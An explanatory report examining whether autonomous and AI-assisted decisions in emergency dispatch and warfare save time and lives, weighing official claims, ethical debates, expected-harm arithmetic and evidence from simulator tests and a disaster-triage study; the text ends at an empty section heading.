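# Do autonomous decisions save time and lives in emergencies and war? The claimed gains and the evidence on harm

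## What is claimed for faster machine decisions, and how the claim can be tested

Autonomous decision-making in emergencies and war means letting a machine choose and carry out an urgent action without a person approving it. Examples include an implanted defibrillator that shocks a failing heart and a ship's gun that opens fire on incoming missiles by itself. Many other systems only rank emergency calls or flag possible military targets, and a person decides what to do. Armies, hospitals and ambulance services have adopted both kinds, largely on the promise that machines decide faster than people and make fewer mistakes. Critics doubt that anyone has shown this, or that the gains outweigh the errors, the civilian deaths and the loss of human judgement.

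### What advocates and critics say

American officials have tended to promise speed and accuracy together. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, said that AI could speed up commanders' decisions and improve their quality and accuracy. *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, an essay by Hill and Gerras, two professors at the U.S. Army War College, quotes her but reaches a much less optimistic conclusion. More recently, officials have given figures for the speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the 2026 American campaign against Iran, said that AI tools turn work that took hours or days into seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, told a conference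 that an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks) could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months.

Some advocates in Britain argue that adopting military AI is an ethical imperative. Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control* reports that Rupert Jones, a retired major general, and speakers from industry made this case on a panel. Jones described war as a race to make better and quicker decisions than the adversary, and said the faster side will probably gain the momentum even if its decisions are imperfect. Keith Dear of the technology company Fujitsu based his argument on the law of armed conflict, which requires an attacker to identify the target positively and to act only where the attack is necessary and proportionate. He said that a machine can be tested against these requirements just as a soldier can, and that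 once the machine does better, withholding the decision from it becomes unethical.

Unlike Hicks's claim, Jones's can hold even if accuracy drops, but it then needs evidence that momentum wins or shortens wars, and that this outweighs the harm from the extra mistakes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth meant another kind of speed when he wrote in January 2026 that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". His memorandum, the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), is mostly about how fast the military adopts new technology. He wants the newest AI models fielded within 30 days of their public release, and evidence that a tool shortens a decision in battle is little help in deciding whether to do that.

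Emergency services make the smaller claim that software might recognise a cardiac arrest sooner than a call handler does, so that the caller gets instructions and the ambulance arrives a little earlier. Call handlers sometimes miss the signs over the telephone, and the patient's chance of survival falls with every minute before chest compressions or a shock.

Toh and Ayoub (2026) present the critics' case at length in *The Business of Military AI*, published in March by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York. They grant that AI may help with supply lines and forecasting repairs, but argue that many claims about its effectiveness in war remain untested and that its errors can turn civilians into targets while real threats go unnoticed. They do not trust a human approver to catch these errors, because commanders under pressure to act quickly may defer to the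 machine, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

Others warn more directly that machines may speed up decisions beyond people's ability to verify them. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) argues that such software increases the pace and scale of decisions and produces recommendations that people struggle to verify independently. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist on the British panel, said people are more likely to go along with a machine decision when they have less time to overrule it. As a remedy, *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) recommends a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal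 engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defences. A person could cancel an obvious mistake in that time but could hardly find out where a target's coordinates came from.

Hill and Gerras accept much of this but draw the opposite conclusion. They expect fast, complex battles to give human approvers too many decisions, and expect the approvers to cope by approving recommendations in bundles, deferring to the machine, or changing the system's settings without permission. Critics infer that someone should slow the machine down, but Hill and Gerras think the approver has become the weak part and that weapons that decide without one are probably inevitable. Both sides agree that hurried people check badly, but they disagree about how well the machine would do if nobody checked its decisions.

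### Who decides and who advises

An autonomous system chooses an action and carries it out without anyone approving that particular action. An implanted defibrillator, for example, monitors the heart's rhythm and delivers a shock, perhaps while the patient is asleep. A loitering munition circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives on it. People still decide where and when to use these machines.

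Some autonomous systems have a human on the loop, meaning that the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it. Examples are an intensive-care ventilator that adjusts a patient's oxygen by itself, with a nurse nearby who can override it, and an air-defence battery in automatic mode. Other systems have a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the action first. A semi-automatic public defibrillator analyses the heart and charges itself, but delivers the shock only when a bystander presses the button. An armed drone may likewise propose a target and wait for its operator's approval. Such approval can be a very limited check, as with the defibrillator, where the bystander can make sure that nobody is touching the patient but cannot check the diagnosis.

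A decision support system ranks, flags or recommends, and a person makes the decision. Examples include software that monitors emergency calls and warns the dispatcher of a possible cardiac arrest, and the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to combine sensor data, detect possible targets and pass them to commanders. The person can take the advice, ignore it, or do something the software never proposed. In practice, the line between recommending and deciding can blur. Hill and Gerras point out that an officer who approves recommendations in bundles is on the loop, even if the officer is still described as "in the loop".

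Official language is often looser than these definitions. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* quotes Hegseth telling senators that "humans make decisions" and also cites the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not specify what is appropriate. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), the directive allows weapons that identify and fire on targets by themselves if senior officials review them first, and broader human input into where and how to use the weapon may be enough to satisfy the standard. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that the directive does not cover decision support systems at all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no "major military operation" should start without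 a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A commander could meet that condition by ordering an operation, even while leaving every target in it to machines.

This matters because much of the evidence cited for autonomy comes from systems that only advise, or that work under close human supervision. Cooper said in the same statement that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Eubank said that all of his command's agents currently work with a human in the loop, while a board considers which tasks to release from supervision. A gain in speed under those conditions does not show the board how many errors its human teams have been catching.

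Human involvement could also make results worse, in which case such evidence understates how well the machine would perform alone. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* gives the example of American carrier pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes crashes more likely. But a launch, unlike choosing targets in a city, is the same short manoeuvre repeated many times, with a clear result.

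It is unclear how much the software now contributes. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that developing targets relies less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite imagery and other human-led work, according to the Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*. If he is right, the pace of a campaign is weak evidence of what AI can do.

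### Time, accuracy, outcome and total harm

Statements about military and medical AI often mix up four measures. Time to a decision is the easiest to record and the easiest to misread, because it depends on when timing starts and stops. Cooper's "seconds" refer to sifting data, and a commander still has to judge the result. An ambulance service that recognises an emergency a minute sooner can send help a minute sooner only if a vehicle is free.

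Accuracy per decision is the share of decisions that turn out to be right. The final outcome is what happens to people, such as whether a patient survives or civilians die. Neither speed nor accuracy guarantees a good outcome, since a correct diagnosis can come too late to help. People often measure outputs instead of outcomes. In *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services*, Cooper (2026) told Congress that American and partner air defences had intercepted over 6,000 attack drones and more than 1,500 ballistic missiles, and called every intercept "a life saved". But some of those drones would have missed or hit empty ground, and a single missile might have killed dozens. Calculating how many lives the intercepts saved requires an estimate of what would have happened without them. The figures are also not evidence for machine decisions, because Cooper was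 crediting cooperation between allies.

Total harm is the damage summed over all decisions, and it can rise while accuracy improves. Lyngaas reports that Michael Kurilla, the retired general who led US Central Command before Cooper, said the command had built a system able to strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours. This figure measures throughput, the number of targets handled in a given time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a staff picks 100 targets a day and gets 10 of them wrong. With new software it picks 1,000 and gets 50 wrong. The error rate halves, but the number of wrongful strikes rises fivefold. Whether this is worse overall depends on what the additional 900 strikes achieved and whether they would have happened anyway over a longer war. Ambulance services face a milder form of the problem because they do not choose how many people fall ill, but software that raises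 too many alarms can still send crews to the wrong addresses.

Hegseth's memorandum orders officials to track deployment speed, operational cycle time, system usage and "mission impact". Mission impact might include final outcomes, but Hegseth did not define the term, and civilian harm is not on the list.

### Baselines and the accuracy terms

A claim that a machine decides better than a human is meaningful only if it specifies which human. The baseline may be the staff now doing the job, trained experts, or lay people. A defibrillator that outperforms a passer-by may be much less capable than a cardiologist, but this matters little at a railway station, where a cardiologist is seldom present. The baseline also includes working conditions, such as whether an analyst has an hour or half a minute to study a target. If the analyst has only half a minute because of the machine, outperforming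 that analyst is weak evidence that the machine improves decisions.

Accuracy can be measured in several ways. Sensitivity is the share of real cases, such as cardiac arrests among emergency calls or military targets in camera footage, that a system detects. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are correct, which matters most to a person deciding whether to believe an alarm.

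Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value can differ widely for the same system. Suppose an ambulance service takes 10,000 calls, 100 of them for cardiac arrest, and uses software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The software finds 90 of the arrests but also raises false alarms on 5% of the other 9,900 calls, or 495. Only 90 of its 585 alarms are correct, a positive predictive value of about 15%. If 1,000 of the 10,000 calls had been arrests, the same software would have produced 900 correct alarms and 450 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 67%. Because positive predictive value depends on how common the real cases are, a figure from one setting does not apply to another where they are more or less common. The same arithmetic applies to software that looks for fighters in a mostly civilian city, where a false alarm can lead to a strike on a civilian.

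In his moral argument, Dear proposed handing authority to a machine that has "a lower false negative" than people do. A false negative is a missed case. If the machine's task is to find military targets, it can eliminate false negatives by flagging everyone, which would endanger civilians as false positives. The criterion would protect them only if the task were to recognise people whom the attacker must spare. Dear's list of legal tests suggests that he would want to count both kinds of error, but his stated criterion includes only false negatives.

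### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use theory to work out the conditions under which a faster but less accurate decision does more good than a slower one, but not whether those conditions hold in a given hospital or war. With simulations and test sets, they can compare machines and people on the same cases, with the right answers known in advance, and can easily repeat the tests. But the results depend on which cases were chosen, and a simulated enemy may not adapt as a real one does.

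A randomised trial assigns the system to patients or staff by chance, so in a large enough trial a difference in results is probably due to the system. Such trials give the best evidence on whether a tool improves outcomes where it was tried. However, they are often too small to detect rare disasters, and nobody runs them on air strikes. Experiments on human supervisors test only whether people notice when the machine is wrong and whether they reject it when it is right. Volunteers at a screen may also behave differently from professionals with lives at stake.

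Accident investigators can trace a failure step by step, often with records that no researcher could otherwise obtain. Because their investigations start from failures and leave out the occasions when the same system worked, they cannot be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

Service records cover real use, sometimes over years and with enough uses to include rare events. But they usually lack a comparison group and contain only what the operator chose to record. How much anyone will record about military AI is uncertain. The Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

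## When a faster decision does more good than harm: the theory

A faster decision pays off when the harm avoided by ending the wait is greater than the harm from any additional mistakes. The expected loss per case, meaning the average over many similar cases, is

c·t + e·h

where c is the harm per minute of delay, t the delay in minutes, e the chance of an error and h the harm per error. Harm can be in any unit as long as both terms use the same one. The examples below count deaths, and all their numbers are invented.

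Now compare a person, with delay t₁ and error rate e₁, to a machine with t₂ and e₂. The machine has the lower expected loss when

c·(t₁ − t₂) > h·(e₂ − e₁)

The left side is the harm avoided by deciding faster, and the right side is the harm added by extra mistakes. A machine that is faster than a person and no less accurate always reduces harm. If it is faster but less accurate, the answer depends on how c compares with h. Suppose the machine saves three minutes. For a patient whose risk of dying rises by one percentage point a minute, this prevents 0.03 deaths on average. If an error causes half a death on average, the machine does more good than harm as long as its error rate is less than six percentage points above the person's. But suppose the decision is whether to bomb a weapons store that will still be there tomorrow. If each minute of waiting causes 0.0001 deaths and a mistake kills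 five civilians, the limit is only 0.006 percentage points.

The same reasoning shows when a human check is worth its delay. If the check takes r minutes and catches a share q of the machine's errors, the loss becomes c·(t + r) + (1 − q)·e·h. This is lower than the loss without a check when

q·e·h > c·r

Suppose the machine picks the wrong building 5% of the time and a reviewer catches half of these errors. For the weapons store, the check prevents 0.125 deaths on average, which justifies a delay of almost 21 hours. For a ship under missile attack, if each minute of delay causes ten deaths and there is a 1% chance that the "missile" is an airliner with 100 people on board, a check that catches half of such errors justifies a delay of at most three seconds.

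In practice, q depends on r, because a reviewer with less time will usually catch fewer errors. Reviewers also sometimes block decisions that were right. If they block a share s of the right decisions, and each block does harm b, the check is worthwhile only when q·e·h > c·r + s·(1 − e)·b. As the machine improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more right decisions to block, so a check that was once worthwhile can start to do more harm than good.

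Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* (2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, and attributes nearly all of AI's impressive achievements up to then to better prediction. In the formula, better prediction mainly lowers e. Choosing h requires judgement, for example about how much worse it is to kill a bystander than to let a fighter escape, and more accurate software does not provide that judgement.

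### Emergency calls: ten more arrests, 198 more false alarms

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 emergency calls, 100 are for cardiac arrest. Staff with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% detect 80 arrests and raise 99 false alarms. Software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97% detects 90 arrests and raises 297 false alarms. The software detects 10 more arrests but raises 198 more false alarms, or about 20 for each extra arrest.

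If every mistake counts the same, the staff do far better than the software, with 119 mistakes to its 307. But missing an arrest is usually much worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose that a missed arrest delays chest compressions by five minutes, and that each minute of delay causes 0.01 deaths on average. Finding ten more arrests then saves half a life on average, so the software is better as long as fewer than one in 396 false alarms causes a death. Whether that holds depends on how busy the service is, because a false alarm on a quiet night sends a spare crew on a wasted trip, but on a busy night another patient may need that crew.

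A dispatcher could question the caller for another half minute before acting on the software's alarm. Suppose this removes half of the false alarms and never dismisses a real arrest. The 90 patients in arrest then wait a combined 45 minutes longer, which causes 0.45 deaths. The extra questioning is justified only if each of the roughly 149 false alarms avoided would have caused more than 0.003 deaths, and if false alarms are that harmful, the service would do better to stay with its staff's own judgement. It is better to send the ambulance at once and ask the questions while it is on the way, which delays help by almost nothing. An air force can launch first and check afterwards only if it can still call off the weapon.

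### Targets: fewer errors per decision, more errors in total

Consider again a military staff that makes 100 targeting decisions a day and gets 10% of them wrong. Suppose that with new software it makes 1,000 a day and gets 4% wrong. Wrong decisions then rise from 10 to 40 a day. To keep them at 10, the error rate would have to fall to 1%.

The number of right decisions also rises from 90 to 960 a day. With 870 more right decisions and 30 more wrong ones, the change is worthwhile if a wrong decision does less than 29 times as much harm as a right one does good. This comparison overstates the software's benefit, because a staff that can pick only 100 targets will presumably pick the most important ones, and the next 900 will matter less.

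Total harm also depends on whether the number of targets is fixed. If the whole war has 10,000 targets, the old staff gets 1,000 of them wrong over 100 days and the new one gets 400 wrong in ten days, so the software prevents 600 errors. If commanders instead keep adding targets because they have the capacity to strike them, total harm can rise for as long as the war lasts.

Making more decisions also leaves less time for people to check each one. Reviewers with ten working hours a day between them have six minutes for each of 100 decisions but only 36 seconds for each of 1,000. If the 10% and 4% are error rates before review, and reviewers catch half the errors at the lower volume but only a tenth at the higher one, the number of wrong decisions that get through rises from five to 36 a day.

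### Could machines obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has made the best-known argument that machines could carry out fewer wrongful killings than people. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he expects machines to be better than soldiers, though not perfect.

His first premise is that soldiers often behave badly, and he supports it with a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's Office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and Marines reported mistreating noncombatants, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. This is good evidence that the human baseline is low, but it doesn't provide an error rate for the formula, because the mistreatment was kicking or hitting people and needlessly damaging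 property, not shooting the wrong person.

The second premise is that much of this behaviour comes from fear, anger and the wish to survive, which machines lack. Troops in the survey were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants when they were very angry. A robot can also hold its fire when it is unsure, because losing the robot is acceptable. But Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helped found a campaign against such weapons, points out in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that remote control also takes soldiers out of danger, and leaves the decision with a person. He is right to compare robots with remote control, because a robot that behaves better than a frightened infantryman may not behave better than a drone operator in an office. Arkin could answer that distance has its own dangers, since he cites work on "numbed killing", in which people who kill from far away stop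 thinking of their victims as human.

Removing emotion is probably not a pure gain either. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as the targets, and that authorisation and routine then wear down moral restraint further. Some of Arkin's own evidence suggests that feelings can hold soldiers back. In interviews he cites with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, only 15% had fired at enemy positions, though 80% had had the chance. If that finding is sound, reluctance to kill is a powerful restraint, and a machine would not have it. A machine would also carry out an order to massacre a village unless someone had programmed it to refuse.

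Arkin's third premise is that engineers can build a machine that recognises civilians and follows the law. He proposed software, which Asaro calls an "ethical governor", that would block any action the law forbids. Arkin himself lists the main parts as unsolved, including telling combatants from noncombatants and turning treaties into rules a machine can use. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, objects in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) that the governor relies entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. If the sensors misidentify a woman in a wheelchair as a tank, the governor will apply the rules for attacking a tank to her.

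Sharkey argues that machines cannot make this distinction because their sensors are too poor, they lack common sense, and the law contains no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Civilians can also lose their protection if they take a direct part in the fighting. Under the Red Cross guidance that Asaro discusses, an act counts as taking a direct part only if it is likely to cause enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is intended to help one side against the other. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) likewise argues that telling a fearful civilian from an attacker requires understanding intentions, which a robot could not do.

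These claims are mostly empirical and old. Sharkey expected machines to achieve no more than limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. Image recognition has since improved greatly, and software that learns from examples doesn't need programmers to write down a definition. Someone would have to test today's systems before relying on his conclusion. However, a machine's ability to judge intentions remains hard to test, because researchers need to know what the people in the footage really intended before they can mark its answers.

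It is even harder to judge proportionality, the rule that forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Sharkey accepts that software can help with what he calls the easy problem, choosing the weapon and aim that do the least damage once someone has decided to attack. His example is a strike near a school with 200 children, where better software might mean that 50 die instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, and there are no established correct answers to test a machine against. Researchers could measure how often a machine agrees with experienced commanders, but agreement would show that the machine was right only if the commanders were right.

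### Objections that no accuracy figure can settle

Asaro would object even if Arkin were correct about all of this, because he separates whether a machine could make these decisions acceptably well from whether it should make them at all. In his view, killing someone lawfully requires a human being to consider that person's life and the reasons for taking it, in every case, and a machine that reaches the right answer has not done this. If software can recognise civilians better than soldiers can, he wants soldiers to use it for advice.

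This position can mean accepting more wrongful strikes. If a machine alone were wrong in 2% of cases, and a person with the machine's advice were wrong in 3% because people sometimes overrule it when it is right, keeping the person would lead to ten more wrongful strikes over 1,000 decisions. Asaro is committed to accepting this, since he demands human review even of a process that is "measurably better than human performance". An advocate of autonomy would reply that the victims of those ten strikes also deserved consideration. Better measurements could show whether human review leads to ten extra strikes or two, but not whether it is justified despite them.

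Asaro argues that a human reviewer must have training, adequate information and time to deliberate, and must be answerable for the result. Whether a given reviewer meets these conditions is an empirical question, so his principle also rules out many systems that officially have a human in the loop. He is more flexible about missile defence, where deliberation may be impossible, and leaves open whether a treaty should exempt it.

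Critics disagree about where the principle comes from. Asaro finds it implicit in the existing laws of war, which were written for people to apply with judgement. But the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), the campaign group that he and Sharkey helped to found, did not claim to have proved it from law, philosophy or science. "We declared a new principle," according to ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*. ICRAC's account seems more candid, but it gives people who do not share the principle little reason to adopt it.

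Many critics make the same point in terms of dignity. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, called the use of force by unmanned systems in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity", according to a post on the ICRC (International Committee of the Red Cross) blog. It is not obvious why death from an autonomous weapon is less dignified than death from an artillery shell. Amanda Sharkey (2018) grants that other weapons also compromise dignity and that the concept is ambiguous, and she advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on it alone. *Robots and Respect*, which follows the debate between Arkin and his critics, concludes that the theoretical case against these weapons is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed but still strong enough to support a ban.

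The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) calls for human control over weapons both to comply with the law and to satisfy ethical concerns. A sufficiently good machine would weaken the legal reason but not the ethical one.

Accountability is partly a moral question and partly an empirical one. Noel Sharkey argues that a robot cannot answer for a wrongful killing, and that the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer could each blame someone else. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom he quotes, reply that trials are only one way to enforce the law, and that insisting on them could block machines that would save civilians. Sharkey answers that more civilians may die if nobody fears punishment. Evidence on how much punishment deters could in principle settle that point, but not whether the families of the dead are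 owed someone who answers for the killing, even if this deters nobody.

### One mistake in every machine

The formula so far treats errors as separate events. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks this misses the main danger. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he points out that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to exist in every identical weapon. People make mistakes too, but thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same one at once. He cites eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific.

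Suppose that 1,000 soldiers each have an independent 1% chance of firing on their own side in a battle. On average ten will do so, and it is almost impossible that 50 will. Now suppose that 1,000 identical machines have a 1% chance of meeting a condition that makes all of them fire on their own side. The average is again ten, but all the wrong shots come in one battle out of 100, and the machines have a perfect record until then. The two forces are equally dangerous if harm is just the total number of wrong shots, but a thousand in an hour could lose a battle or start a war, which is far worse than ten in each of a hundred battles.

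The contrast is less sharp in practice. Soldiers can all act on the same false intelligence report. Engineers who find a flaw can also correct it in every machine, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one. But the correction comes after the first disaster, and an enemy who discovers the flaw will try to trigger it everywhere at once.

Scharre also considers how much damage a failing weapon can do before someone stops it, which he calls its damage potential. This depends on the weapon's power, speed, range and ammunition, and on how long a person takes to intervene. He compares weapons that could all use the same radar-seeking sensor. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that someone has chosen. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for over two and a half hours, so it has more chances to find a wrong target, but it can hit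 only one. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it had no missiles left. If a person had to approve each shot, the first might still hit a wrong target, but the operator could then stop the rest.

In the formula so far, speed has only reduced the harm from delay. When a fault persists, speed also increases the number of errors made before anyone can react. If a weapon fires once a minute and its operator needs five minutes to notice a fault, about five shots go wrong. At ten shots a minute, about 50 do. A human check is then worth more than q·e·h, because catching one error can prevent all the later ones.

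In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre extends the worry to machines on opposing sides. Trading algorithms have caused stock prices to collapse within minutes, and regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading. Armies have no equivalent, so he fears that machines reacting to one another could start a "flash war". Noel Sharkey likewise warns that nobody can predict what happens when machines with unknown programs meet. No army can test for this, since it does not have the enemy's software.

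### The side that waits for approval

Advocates can accept all these risks and still argue that there is no choice, because a side that waits for human approval will lose to one that does not. Scharre himself thinks speed gives a clear competitive advantage. Like Rupert Jones in his claim about momentum, these advocates assume that speed wins wars and that this advantage outweighs the additional mistakes. They also assume that human approval is what slows decisions down, and that the enemy will stop requiring it.

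Human approval slows some military decisions much more than others. If finding and striking a target takes an hour, and approval takes two minutes of that, removing approval saves about 3% of the time. If a missile will arrive in thirty seconds, waiting for approval would leave no time to fire at it. The argument for removing approval is therefore strong for close-in defence and much weaker for planned strikes on buildings, but advocates often use close-in defence to support a general rule.

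There is also reason to doubt that faster targeting wins wars. Early airpower enthusiasts expected to defeat an enemy by bombing its industry, but assessments of the bombing of Germany found that it would not have succeeded without the ground campaign (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). American forces later applied computers to the same ideas in Vietnam and still lost the war. Lindsay (2023) argues that the uncertainty of conflict tends to frustrate ambitious military automation, and that automation's side effects may include unmanageable bureaucracy and long, limited wars whose suffering goes largely unnoticed. These examples show that efficient targeting is not enough for victory, but not that an army can safely be slower than an equal opponent.

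Even if faster decisions give one side an advantage, both sides may end up worse off if both speed up. Suppose two rivals each expect a loss of 10 if both keep human approval and 15 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that side loses 5 and the other loses 20. Each side is then better off dropping approval whatever the other does, so both lose 15 instead of 10. The remedy in this case is an agreement to keep human approval. Ambulance services do not face this problem, because faster dispatch does not make a cardiac arrest progress faster.

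Anderson and Waxman think a ban on autonomous weapons is unworkable because they expect the weapons to arrive gradually anyway. Asaro replies that no technology is inevitable, and that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions did not eliminate those weapons but made them harder to sell profitably and to use without repercussions. A ban on autonomous weapons may be harder to verify than a ban on landmines, which inspectors can count, because whether a drone waits for approval may depend on a software setting that its owner could change as soon as the inspectors leave.

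## Machines compared with people in simulators, test sets and war games

To put numbers into the formula, researchers need delays and error rates for both machines and people, which are easiest to measure in simulators and on test sets. Machines did better than people in many of these comparisons, but in some of those the people had less information or less practice at the test. Some of the answers counted as correct were also only other people's opinions.

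### Sorting disaster tweets and images

Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025) at Cranfield University in England make one of the strongest claims for autonomy in emergencies. In *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management*, they report that their system was 38.93% more accurate than people with experience of disasters, and that its accuracy was 60.94% more stable than a simpler program's.

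The system works through a "scenario" of five decisions, which the researchers call levels. At the first level, it decides whether a tweet with a picture is informative about a disaster. At the second, it sorts a tweet into one of four categories, such as damaged infrastructure or rescue efforts, and at the third it judges whether the damage in a tweet is severe. At the fourth, it decides whether a satellite image shows major damage, and at the fifth, whether a drone image shows a destroyed building. The program draws each item at random from a store of examples, so a scenario does not follow one disaster as it unfolds.

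Each level has an "enabler" model that gives every possible answer about a tweet or image a confidence score, for example 0.85 for "severe damage". A separate agent receives only these scores and a code for the level, not the tweet or image itself, and either picks an answer or, when uncertain, requests another example. The agent learned by trial and error over 80 million steps. It gained one point for a right answer, lost five for a wrong one and lost one for each request. A wrong answer also ended the scenario.

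The researchers compared the agent with 61 people: 30 volunteers, 19 disaster victims and 12 "stakeholders" involved in rescue or relief. They recruited the participants through social media and personal contacts, and 52 were Indian. The participants completed 421 scenarios on a website, where they saw the tweets and images but not the enabler models' scores. They chose the right answer 63.34% of the time, while the agent did so 88% of the time over 1,809 scenarios. The reported 38.93% is the relative difference between these figures, which are about 25 percentage points apart.

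The 60.94% figure does not involve people at all. It compares the agent with a benchmark program that always picks the answer with the highest score, and that was right 82.01% of the time. The standard deviation of accuracy, which measures how much the results vary, was 0.3841 for the benchmark and 0.15 for the agent, a fall of about 61%. However, these two numbers are probably not comparable. If a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the standard deviation follows directly from the accuracy p:

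√(p(1 − p))

At 82.01% accuracy this gives 0.384, which matches the benchmark's figure. At 88% it gives 0.325, more than twice the agent's figure of 0.15. The agent's figure is possible only if someone first averaged its decisions in groups, which smooths out much of the variation. On the benchmark's method the agent would be about 15% more stable, a difference due entirely to its higher accuracy.

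Some of the other results are also inconsistent. Dcruz and colleagues write that the agent earned the perfect score of 5 in 1,736 of its 1,809 scenarios, but they give its average score as 1.4. With that many perfect scores, the average must be at least about 4.6. An average of 1.4 is roughly what one would expect from an agent that gets 88% of single decisions right and so finishes about half of its scenarios without a mistake.

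Even if the 88% is correct, it measures agreement with labels from crowdsourced workers, and the researchers themselves call those labels noisy. The enabler models had trained on thousands of tweets about the same seven disasters of 2017, with labels from the same source, so they had learned how those workers tended to distinguish, for example, informative tweets from uninformative ones. The participants had only a short tutorial. Someone who has lived through a flood may have good reasons to call a tweet informative when the workers labeled it uninformative, but the test counts this as an error.

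The researchers also merged some damage categories, relabelling minor damage as "major damage" in the satellite images but as "no damage" in the drone images. A participant who saw a slightly damaged building in both kinds of image and gave the same answer each time would have got one wrong. A model can learn such a rule from examples, even if the rule is arbitrary.

The human results suggest that the test measured something other than skill in disaster management. Stakeholders were right 65.22% of the time, victims 65.80% and volunteers about 61%. If professional experience helped with these questions, the stakeholders should have scored higher than the victims, although with only 12 stakeholders the study could easily have missed a modest advantage. The researchers think people became less accurate as they completed more scenarios, and they attribute some of the errors to this "community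 disaster fatigue". Their evidence is the accuracy of the busiest participant in each group, but the busiest volunteer was more accurate than the average volunteer.

An average over five levels can also hide the errors that matter most. The enabler model for satellite images was almost perfect, but the one for drone images identified only 47% of the destroyed buildings, so a rescue team that relied on it alone would miss more than half of the places where people might be trapped. The study also doesn't show how the models would perform in the next disaster, because all the drone images were taken after a single hurricane, Michael.

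The study shows that software can apply a set of labels more consistently than people who have barely practised with them. This could be useful when thousands of images arrive in an hour, but the researchers did not measure how long the software or the people took. They also did not test the most practical alternative, a person who sees both the image and the model's scores. None of the answers led to action, such as sending a boat or choosing which of two villages should get a helicopter they both needed.

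### Dogfights

The best-known combat test had a much better human opponent. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a tournament of simulated dogfights between programs from eight teams. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot and won all five rounds.

The simulator gave the program exact data on the other aircraft's position, which a real pilot has to work out from sensors and by sight. The program also scored many of its hits in head-on gun attacks, which American pilots may not practise because of the danger of collision. Its aim and reaction time were real advantages, but some of its margin came from this data and from the lack of danger in a simulated collision.

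DARPA and the Air Force then moved such programs into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board who could take over. The programs first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew it in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA reported that the safety pilots did not need to take control during the dogfights, but it did not say who won. It also reported that engineers had changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, which gives some idea of how much work it takes to move from a simulator to a real aircraft.

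Unlike most of the systems in this section, the dogfighting programs carried out their own decisions, while a human supervised and could intervene. The flights are therefore real evidence that a machine can manoeuvre a fighter safely at close range under supervision, but weak evidence that it fights better than a pilot. They did not test whether it can tell an enemy aircraft from a friendly one or an airliner, because the organisers had already chosen its opponent.

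### Battle plans in seconds

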